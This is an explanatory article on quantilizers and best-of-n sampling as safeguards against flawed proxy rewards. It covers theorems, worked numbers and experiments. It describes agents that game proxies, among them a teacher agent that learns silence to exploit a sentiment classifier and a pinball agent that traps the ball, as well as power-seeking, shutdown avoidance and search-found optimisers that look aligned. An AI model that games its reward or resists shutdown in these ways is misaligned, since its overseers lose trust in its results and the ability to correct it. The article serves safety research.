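Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of the utilities always switches the rule from favouring the first set to favouring the second. They prove that, for any utility function, such a rule favours the second set under at least as many rearrangements as it favours the first. If there are n suitable rearrangements that never produce the same result, it favours the second set at least n times as often. Staying alive leaves more outcomes open than dying, and in this sense most goals lead an agent with a retargetable rule to seek power, whether or not it is a maximiser.

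A quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution over Pac-Man's three outcomes is retargetable for every q. The table gives its probability of death.

| q | Death ranked first | Death ranked second | Death ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (maximiser) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 (imitation) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaged over the rankings, Pac-Man survives two times out of three whatever q is. If an agent avoided shutdown in 999 possible outcomes and allowed it in one, a uniform quantilizer would avoid shutdown 99.9% of the time on average, even at q = 1. A larger q does not help, because the bias towards power is already in γ.

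The result counts all rearrangements of the utilities equally, but designers choose goals deliberately, so it does not give the probability that a real system will seek power. The result also depends on what the options are. If they are motor commands for a robot, random choices mostly produce harmless twitching, but they are nearly useless as a base distribution, as in the coffee-making example.

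A base distribution protects against power-seeking if such behaviour is rare in it. MIRI makes this point about superintelligent systems that would otherwise tend to seize resources. If people resist being replaced in one case in a million, a 10% quantilizer based on their behaviour will resist in at most one case in 100,000, whatever its utility function.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

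This protection requires that the agent's model also give power-seeking a low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learned imitator of a trusted person may not. They study agents trained with a limit on their KL divergence from such an imitator.

They start from the fact that training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things the person does, but only lightly for allowing things the person never does. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the person.

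Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that could describe the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person well so far. Construct a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the agent's proxy goal almost perfectly.
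2. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, enough to describe the goal, the event, a target level of performance and a search procedure.
3. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no past data can favour one over the other. The imitator must therefore give the second at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first.
4. The agent can wait for the event and then act as the second program predicts. This costs it a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

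More training data helps little, because it only covers events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer based on such an imitator has the same weakness, but a moderate q gives it little room to exploit that weakness. If Δ is 100 bits and the imitator gives the switch only the minimum probability, a 10% quantilizer over complete policies would switch about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. A quantilizer that ranks each decision separately can depart from the imitator by 3.3 bits each time, so it could use up the 100 bits in about 30 decisions, although the limit on each decision would still prevent it from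 making the whole switch in one step.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

The theorem describes an imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the unmodified model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

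The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used up much of the KL budget, but continuing it added almost no KL divergence, because after several empty lines in a row a model assigns high probability to more of them. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into each conversation.

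When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the agents' conversations with the unmodified model's, it chose the unmodified model's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget as in shorter ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

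A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has a q of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the imitator probably overstated how common this is, making r greater than 1 for the behaviour the agent learned. A 10% quantilizer selects far less strongly, with a divergence of only 2.3 nats. The experiment tested whether an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but not whether strategies that nearly maximise reward are generally simple, which the theorem also needs.

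### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It ranks its hypotheses about the person it imitates by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help.

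Suppose two hypotheses remain. One predicts action A with 60% probability and B with 40%. The other predicts A with 60%, B with 39% and C with 1%. The pessimistic imitator gives A 60%, B 39% and C nothing, and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time. Whichever hypothesis is true, the imitator does not give any action a higher probability than that hypothesis does.

The r in the cost bound is then at most 1, so a quantilizer that uses this imitator keeps its original guarantee relative to the real person. It can also act without asking for help whenever the pessimistic probabilities add up to at least q, because dividing them by q then gives a total of at least 1, which is enough for a full distribution. In the example they add up to 99%, and a 10% quantilizer needs only 10%.

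The guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses describe the person correctly. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With a smaller α, the imitator is safer but keeps more hypotheses, which agree less, so it asks for help more often. Requests eventually become rare because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

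Nobody knew how to compute this imitator efficiently when the paper appeared. Developers could approximate it by training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them gives. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Several models trained on similar data could easily share a mistake.

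### Recursive quantilizers

Imitation limits an agent to variations on what people already do. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from, and one ambitious answer is that the AI could help improve them. Demski first proposed this idea, called *recursive quantilizers*, in July 2018, according to LessWrong, and developed it in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020).

The agent quantilizes over question-answering systems instead of ordinary actions. Anyone can ask such a system to solve a problem, suggest a safe distribution over question-answering systems, or suggest a way to score them. Humans supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule. Each later round draws two systems independently from the previous round's output and quantilizes again, using the distribution from one and the scoring rule from the other. Because the draws are independent, no system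 judges itself. The process stops when another round makes no difference.

Demski objects that the bound on the probability of catastrophe gets worse with each round. If the first distribution has a probability c of producing a catastrophic system, the bound after one round is c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 10%, a bound that grows tenfold per round reaches 100% after six rounds. The scheme might still be safe if detection of catastrophes improved with every round. For example, if the risk halved each time, the total over any number of rounds would be less than twice the risk in the first. Demski does not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

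A second problem is drift, because a single bad scoring rule can select a bad system, which then supplies a bad distribution or scoring rule to the next round. Many coherent sets of values differ from human ones, and the process could settle on any of them. Demski suspects that in any distribution people could write down, these sets are more common than the narrow set people want. If so, c would be larger than q, and the bound would be above 100% from the first round.

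In later comments, Demski suggests sampling small modifications of a system that is already good. Catastrophic systems would then have to be rare only among its near neighbours. But "near" is hard to define. A modified system might give almost the same answers but slightly prefer successors with the opposite values. Demski also suggests stopping the process unless each new system is better than all earlier ones and has a much lower risk of catastrophe. The earlier systems would have to estimate that risk, so one bad estimate could undermine every later step.

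The proposal therefore still needs a trustworthy distribution to start from, arguably a better one than an ordinary quantilizer needs. Demski came to suspect quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project. Shah has suggested a slower iteration, in which people learn from AI systems and become more capable while staying as safe as before. Their new behaviour would then provide the next γ.

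### Handing the task to a maximiser

Even with a good γ, an agent might escape its limits by building another agent without them. Armstrong argued that a satisficer might become a maximiser, since maximising easily meets any threshold. According to MIRI, Taylor replied that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If γ gives delegating to a maximiser a very low probability, a quantilizer will avoid it, even if the maximiser would get a higher score.

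The cap on probabilities makes this claim precise. If γ delegates with probability d, a quantilizer delegates with probability at most d/q. If d is one in a million and q is 10%, that limit is one in 100,000. Over 1,000 separate decisions, the chance of delegating at least once is then at most 1%, provided that d is no higher in any situation the agent meets.

However, people consider some kinds of delegation normal. Someone arranging a difficult timetable might well run an optimisation program. If people do this at least 10% of the time and it gets the best scores, a 10% quantilizer will always do it. The expected harm is still at most ten times what people cause with such programs, so the claim depends on how rarely γ delegates to dangerous maximisers.

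When γ is learned, the relevant d is the model's probability, not the true one. Cohen and colleagues expect an imitator to be slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as "run a powerful search for the highest score".

An agent can also delegate without meaning to. Demski and Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* that a search over any space rich enough to contain agents may find a solution that is itself an optimiser with different goals, which would have an incentive to look aligned. Plans that ordinary people would write are unlikely to contain such an optimiser, because few people could write a capable one by accident. The outputs of a model prompted to imitate extraordinary programmers are more likely to contain one.

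### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed *targeted impact*, a way to ease the trade-off between power and safety. As MIRI describes it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. This might give them a larger share of the benefits of maximising than of its drawbacks.

Jermyn could not follow the argument that this was an improvement, because the proposal seemed to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilizing, with exactly the same condition at the end. Jermyn asked readers to explain it, but none of the replies did.

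Designers who know more about the hidden costs can prove a tighter bound for the same algorithm. Suppose an agent redesigns a factory, its score measures output accurately, and all hidden costs fall outside the factory. If these costs average 2 among designs at every level of output, selecting for output does not increase them. A 0.1% quantilizer would have an expected hidden cost of 2, whereas Taylor's theorem alone allows 2,000. But the designers would have to know that factories with higher output do no more outside harm on average than others, and in that case a maximiser's expected hidden cost would also be 2.

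## How can a quantilizer be built, and what did the tests show?

An agent that can draw actions from γ and score them with U needs very little else to quantilize. It doesn't have to calculate the probability of any action or find the exact threshold. The simplest algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N actions from γ, allowing repeats.
2. Rank them by proxy utility.
3. Pick one at random from the top qN.

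With q = 10% and N = 100, for example, the agent picks one of its ten best draws.

### The cap holds for any sample size

If qN is a whole number, this algorithm never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, even when N is small. Let m = qN be the number of draws the agent keeps. Each draw produces action a with probability γ(a), so a appears Nγ(a) times on average. Each copy that survives the ranking has a 1/m chance of being the agent's choice. Even if every copy survived, the probability of choosing a would be

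P(a) ≤ (1/m) × Nγ(a) = γ(a)/q.

Taylor's bound on expected cost follows from this cap, so it also holds exactly. The proof does not depend on how good the ranking is.

The agent loses some proxy utility. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that no rule under the cap can have a higher expected score than the ideal quantilizer, and sampling only a few plans usually gives a lower one. With the hundred plans, ten draws have a 35% chance of missing all of plans 91 to 100, and the agent then has to take a worse plan.

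| Draws | Draws kept | Expected proxy utility | Guaranteed value (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91.4 | 71.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.4 | 75.4 |
| Ideal 10% quantilizer | – | 95.5 | 75.5 |

With ten draws, the agent keeps only the best one, a rule usually called best-of-n. If qN is not a whole number, the agent should round it up. With 25 draws and q = 10%, keeping three gives a cap of 8.3, while keeping two would raise it to 12.5.

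An agent that faces the same decision many times could instead estimate the threshold once, then for each decision draw actions until one beats it. The cap depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the agent uses the tenth-best score of 100 draws, there is about an 8% chance that less than 6% of γ's probability lies above that score. In that case, some actions would be more than 16 times as likely as under γ, and would stay that way until someone re-estimated the threshold.

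### The price of a small quantile

Picking one of N draws from γ can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under γ. An agent therefore needs at least 1/q draws to use the full factor of 1/q, and it has to score every one of them. This takes little computation for q = 10%, but much more if q is one in a million or if scoring an action requires a long simulation.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average score also rises only slowly as q shrinks. Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that shrinking q takes a lot of computation for a small gain, and that developers would probably do better with a bigger model trained for longer.

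Sampling fails when good actions are rare enough. If one human attempt in a trillion would cure cancer, an agent that generated and scored 1,000 plans per second would need about 32 years to score a trillion. If it sampled only a million plans, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one that works.

People who commented on Jermyn's post suggested ways to avoid repeated sampling. One was to filter a model's outputs once and train a second model on the best of them. Another applies when the training data already include rewards, as recordings of a video game would. Developers can train a model on actions and rewards together, then ask it for an action whose reward is in the top 5% of those seen. If the model is exact, the rules of conditional probability give

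P(a | top 5%) = γ(a) × P(top 5% | a)/0.05 ≤ γ(a)/0.05,

which is the quantilizer's cap. Both methods move the cost from each decision to training, but the cap then holds only as well as the trained model reproduces the distribution it is supposed to learn.

### Guarding only against costs that a program can learn

In the comments on Taylor's 2015 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he saw no tractable algorithm for the general case and no normal way to train such an agent, because nobody can compute the worst case over all possible costs. He proposed protecting only against cost functions that a program can learn and evaluate efficiently. Developers could then train the agent together with an adversary that chooses the cost function, for example by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting neural networks.

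Taylor replied that sampling is enough when q is not too low, and also suggested a betting game. One program chooses actions, and a second program, the detector, bets that a given action came from the agent and not from γ. Christiano answered that he had this in mind for cases where drawing 1/q samples would be too slow and the agent has to search.

The odds can enforce the cap. Suppose each action is equally likely to come from the agent or from γ, and the detector stakes an amount c(a) on the agent. It wins c(a) if it is right and loses c(a)/q if it is wrong, so its average profit is

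½ (E<sub>P</sub>[c] − (1/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[c]).

If no detector can make a profit, the agent satisfies Taylor's cost constraint. Training therefore rewards the agent for a high U and penalises it for the detector's winnings.

These odds make the test easier for the agent than one that requires perfect imitation. In Christiano's example, people playing a video game sometimes collect a star, and the agent can't learn how. A detector that only had to tell them apart would learn that anyone who collects a star is human. At ten to one, betting on the agent whenever no star is collected makes a profit only if people miss the star less than 10% of the time. Christiano's post *Mimicry and meeting halfway* addresses this kind of mismatch because practical AI systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others. It proposes that the human demonstrators adapt too, in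 this case by not collecting the star.

The agent gives up protection against any harm that the detector can't recognise. In Taylor's trading example, the detector would have to recognise that a million purchases and sales spell out a hostile program. Rare harms are also hard to learn. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability one in a million, and the action's probability under γ is one in a trillion. The detector would almost never see the action in training and would gain very little from flagging it. But if the action did 100 million units of harm, the agent's expected harm from it would be 100 units, whereas a true 10% quantilizer's would be at most 0.001.

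The agents that Liu and colleagues found straying beyond the base policy were also trained with learned estimates, in this case estimates of the probability ratios.

### An early test on a small grid

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues tested their agent, which picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. One, two or four of these were goals with a reward of 0.9, one had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and empty squares gave 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, and with a soft-max version of it that chooses more randomly. Each agent took a million steps in each of 100 runs.

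The table gives the average true reward. The last row shows the reward an ideal quantilizing agent would get by choosing evenly among the goals and the false square. This reward is the same for all three values of δ because they all allow the same squares.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
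| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ideal quantilizing agent | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false square. With two or four goals, the quantilizing agent did far better than Q-learning and roughly as well as the idealised agent, but with one goal and the higher thresholds it did much worse than the idealised agent. At δ = 0.8 it must have ended up on the false square in nearly every run, though an even choice between that square and the goal would put it there only half the time. Everitt and colleagues don't explain this, but the program may have settled before it had found the goal, which the idealised agent never does.

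Individual runs also differed widely from the averages, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that settles on one square gets either a good reward or none.

### Three games with flawed scores

Carey ran a more demanding test in 2019, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. Carey gave the agents a deliberately flawed reward in each of three standard test environments.

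| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step before the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and the proxy is its average ankle angle. This is plausible to reward, since leaning forward helps in walking and was associated with better performance in the human demonstrations. In Video Pinball, a player can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey's penalty makes this trick undesirable.

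Carey played all the Mountain Car games by hand. Carey and a student volunteer played the Hopper games, which took them about four hours. Carey gives the Hopper total as 3,835, although the two players' counts add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from a public dataset.

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to predict the player's next move in those games. The imitator was the same kind of network trained on all the games. Carey gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5 but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. The third agent in each task was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

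The reinforcement learners all got high proxy rewards and low true rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, because finishing would have ended its reward. The robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, which is true for the reinforcement learning baseline but true for the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

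### Why the results differ from the theory

Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, and there the quantilizer lost to imitation. It won clearly in a task that the guarantee doesn't cover.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an improvement over imitation only if selection raises the proxy score enough to offset the possible increase in hidden cost. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy score rose as q fell. Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball, where the networks trained on high-scoring games did not reliably score higher, so there was no reliable gain to offset the added risk.

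Carey names two sources of error that could have caused this. The quantilizer learns from a limited sample of demonstrations rather than the base distribution itself, and the trained network only approximates the behaviour in the selected games. At q = 1%, the sample was only about nine games in Mountain Car, 38 in Hopper and four in Video Pinball. The quantilizer learned from better games than the imitator but from far fewer of them, so the comparison mixes the two effects. Training another imitator on an equally small random selection would have separated them.

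In Hopper, imitation was also inexact because the trained network averaged its predictions. The players could push each joint forwards, push it backwards or leave it alone. If the network gave a forward push and a backward push a probability of one half each, the joint did not move. A true quantilizer would have picked one of the two at random, and would never take an action that the players never took. Small errors like this add up over a game, because each one can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers.

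The quantilizer did well in Hopper probably because of the choice of proxy. Players who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of games by lean were better ones to copy. The reinforcement learner leaned far beyond anything in the demonstrations, to a point where a greater lean no longer meant better hopping. Quantilizers are meant to exploit this pattern, but Hopper is only one task, and with five runs per setting, the smaller differences in the other two tasks could be chance.

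Carey concluded that quantilizing may be useful in many more cases than the theory covers, for example when the proxy is fairly close to the true reward.

### Few later tests

Direct tests of quantilizers are rare. In June 2016, the forum user agilecaveman shared a write-up, *Exploring Notions of "Utility Approximation" and testing quantilizers*, which drew no comments. Carey wrote in *When to use quantilization* that the idea had received little attention from AI safety researchers, partly because they weren't sure what formal problem it solves that other algorithms don't. No later published experiments appear to test a quantilizer by name, even from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have mostly tested related methods, such as the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues compared.

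Carey says that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered the method in 2017, without using the name, as a way for an agent to plan with a learned model of the world. Their proxy is the performance the model predicts, so the hidden cost comes from the model's mistakes. They did not analyse in much detail why the method worked.

A test with a language model would avoid the main difficulties in Carey's experiments. If developers use the model's own output as γ, they can draw as many samples as their computing budget allows, and they don't need a second network to imitate the selected ones. One forum commenter thought such a quantilizer would be easy to build today, but expected it to perform too poorly to be practical.

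## What do the guarantees say about choosing the best of many language-model answers?

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use, and developers apply it to improve a model's answers without further training. The language model's distribution over answers serves as the base distribution γ, whether or not it is trustworthy, and the reward model's score serves as the proxy utility U.

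### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

As shown earlier, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under γ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a draw from γ scores no higher than answer a, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a if all n draws score at most as high as a but not all of them score lower, which has probability

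F<sup>n</sup> − (F⁻)<sup>n</sup> = γ(a) × (F<sup>n−1</sup> + F<sup>n−2</sup>F⁻ + … + (F⁻)<sup>n−1</sup>).

The bracket has n terms, none larger than 1, so the probability is at most nγ(a). For a rare answer with the highest score, every term is close to 1 and the probability almost reaches this limit. When n is 10, a rare answer with a median score is about 50 times less likely than under γ.

Taylor's bound therefore applies with 1/q = n, and the expected hidden cost is at most nk.

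This protection disappears if developers let n grow without limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If one answer in a million fools the reward model completely, best-of-100 returns such an answer at most once in 10,000 prompts, but best-of-1,000,000 returns one 63% of the time.

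### Best-of-n and a quantilizer with the same cap

Best-of-n has the same worst-case cost factor as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but it favours answers more gradually as their scores rise. The table assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that no single answer is common.

| | Best-of-n | Quantilizer, q = 1/n | Values at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | n | n | 10 and 10 |
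| Average score | n/(n + 1) | 1 − 1/(2n) | 0.909 and 0.95 |
| KL divergence from γ | ln n − (n − 1)/n | ln n | 1.40 and 2.30 |
| Chi-squared divergence from γ | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | n − 1 | 4.3 and 9 |

Taylor's optimality theorem implies that best-of-n cannot have a higher average score than a quantilizer with the same bound on hidden cost. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to reach an average score of 0.95, and its bound is then nearly twice that of a quantilizer with the same average.

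If designers limit the KL divergence instead, best-of-n has the higher average score. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1.40 has a q of about 25% and an average score of 0.877. Designers who know only the average hidden cost should therefore prefer the quantilizer, but those with good reason to think the errors are thin-tailed may do better with best-of-n.

It also matters where the errors are. If all the hidden cost is spread evenly across the top tenth of answers, a 10% quantilizer multiplies the expected cost by 10 and best-of-10 multiplies it by 6.5. If it is all in the top thousandth, both multiply it by about 10.

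Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula for best-of-n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws, which is usually true of long answers.

### Competing with a good policy

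Taylor's bound does not show whether best-of-n will find good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this question by comparing a selection rule with a good policy, meaning any way of answering the prompt that earns a high true reward. The rule's regret is the good policy's expected true reward minus the rule's expected true reward. Rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, taken here to be 1.

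Their results depend on two quantities:

- ε², the mean squared error of the reward model on answers drawn from γ;
- the *coverage coefficient*, C, which is the probability ratio of the good policy to γ, averaged over the good policy's own answers.

C is 1 if the good policy is γ itself, and large if the good policy relies on answers that γ rarely gives. It equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1.

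For every rule, however it uses its draws and scores, there is a problem in which its regret is at least a quarter of ε√C. The aim is therefore a rule whose regret is never much more than ε√C.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most about

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The first term falls as n grows because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the good policy's. The second term is the possible loss from errors in the reward model, which the cap limits in the same way as for a quantilizer.

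Suppose C is 16 and ε is 0.002, so the target, ε√C, is 0.008. With 100 draws, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.02. With 400, both are 0.04. With 10,000, the first is nearly zero, but the second has grown to 0.2.

Huang and colleagues construct problems where the regret of best-of-n grows in proportion to ε√n, so the rise at large n is not just a weakness of the proof. They also show that, even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε<sup>2/3</sup> as the reward model improves, while the best possible rule's shrinks in proportion to ε.

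Best-of-n is nearly optimal under a stronger condition, which limits the good policy's largest probability ratio instead of its average ratio. If the largest ratio is also 16, about 100 draws are enough to reduce the bound to about 0.02. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition whenever they meet the weaker one. A policy that draws only from γ's correct answers makes them all more likely by the same factor, so its average and largest ratios are equal.

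### A rule that does not get worse with more draws

In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by a weight,

w(a) = max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β).

Developers choose β, and a larger β gives a more cautious rule. The algorithm then proceeds in three steps:

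1. It draws N answers and finds the λ for which their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through a second set of N draws, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one further draw if it accepts none.

With exact probabilities, this rule maximises the expected score minus a chi-squared penalty. For the hundred plans, β = 2.1 gives λ = 80. The agent then draws from plans 81 to 100, and plan 100 is 20 times as likely as plan 81. Its largest probability ratio is about 9.5 and its average score is 93.7. The 10% quantilizer has a largest ratio of 10 and an average score of 95.5.

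Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

N does not appear in this expression, so further draws cannot push performance below the guarantee. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which is within a constant factor of the best any rule can achieve. In the example, β would be 0.0005, each term would be 0.008, and the algorithm would need a few thousand draws or more. But developers usually do not know ε or C, so they have to find β by testing.

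A rule that is optimal in this sense may still limit harm only weakly. If high scores are rare enough, its largest probability ratio can be as high as 1 + 1/β, or about 2,000 in the example, compared with at most 400 for best-of-400.

### What the tests found

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU). They used five small language models and four reward models, and generated about 20,000 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single draw, for the language model Mistral-7B.

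| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draw, and the pessimistic rule prevented this loss. With the two largest reward models, best-of-8,192 did as well or better. The comparison gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as the pessimistic rule, which their theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers.

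These results also show that a worst-case bound can be far from typical behaviour. At n = 8,192, Taylor's theorem allows the average hidden cost to grow 8,192-fold, yet accuracy rose substantially with three of the four reward models.

### Two different promises

Huang and colleagues' guarantee concerns how far a rule falls short of a good policy, while Taylor's concerns how much more harm it does than γ. The difference is clear if the regret of a rule P is split into three parts:

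E<sub>good</sub>[V] − E<sub>P</sub>[V] = (E<sub>good</sub>[V] − E<sub>good</sub>[U]) + (E<sub>good</sub>[U] − E<sub>P</sub>[U]) + (E<sub>P</sub>[U] − E<sub>P</sub>[V]).

The first part is the amount by which the score underrates the good policy. The second is the amount by which P's score falls short of the good policy's score, and the third is the amount by which the score overrates P's own choices. Taylor's theorem limits only the third part, to at most k/q. It therefore doesn't assume that understatement is limited or that γ ever produces a good answer. To compete with a good policy, a rule must also keep the first two parts small. This requires a reward model that scores good answers highly and a base model that produces them often enough for the rule to find them.

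Taylor's bound on harm can be much tighter. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except four in a million, which it scores as 1 when their true reward is 0. Then ε is 0.002, as before, and k is 0.000004. For best-of-400, Taylor's bound limits the expected hidden cost to 0.0016, while the error term in Huang and colleagues' bound is 0.04. If the errors were small and spread over all answers, Huang and colleagues' term would be tighter.

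### The quantilizer under another name

Later work on the same problem arrived at a quantilizer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that numerical true rewards often mean little, because people usually judge answers by comparing them in pairs. They therefore measure a rule by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is better than a fresh draw from γ, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, roughly how often it picks the wrong winner between two draws from γ.

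On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but it still gets worse if n is too large. Sriraman and Block prevent this with a penalty on the amount by which probability ratios exceed a cap M. The best rule under this penalty draws from the top 1/M of γ by score. This rule, which they call E<sub>M</sub>-regularized best-of-N, is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They implement it with the sampling method described earlier, picking at random from the top N/M of N draws.

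Their guarantee applies Taylor's argument to the chance that the reward model picks the wrong winner. If this happens in 1% of comparisons between two answers drawn from γ, it happens in at most 10% when one of the answers comes from a 10% quantilizer instead. The reward model picks the quantilizer's answer in 95% of comparisons, so the quantilizer's true win rate is at least 85%. For best-of-10, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 81%. Drawing more answers only brings the sampled rule closer to the ideal quantilizer. With N draws, its win rate according to the reward model is within 1/N of the ideal.

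Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues can have a regret many times larger when win rate is the goal. But win rate does not measure how bad a losing answer is. If the hidden harm of plan 100 rose from 200 to two million, every rule's win rate on the hundred plans would stay the same. The result therefore suits tasks such as writing and conversation better than tasks where one answer could do great harm. The paper reports no experiments.

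### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to e<sup>λU</sup>, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With λ = 0 it samples from γ, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The largest ratio is still at most n, but for a fixed λ it also levels off as n increases. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is 10, the ratio levels off at about 10 and the average score at about 0.90.

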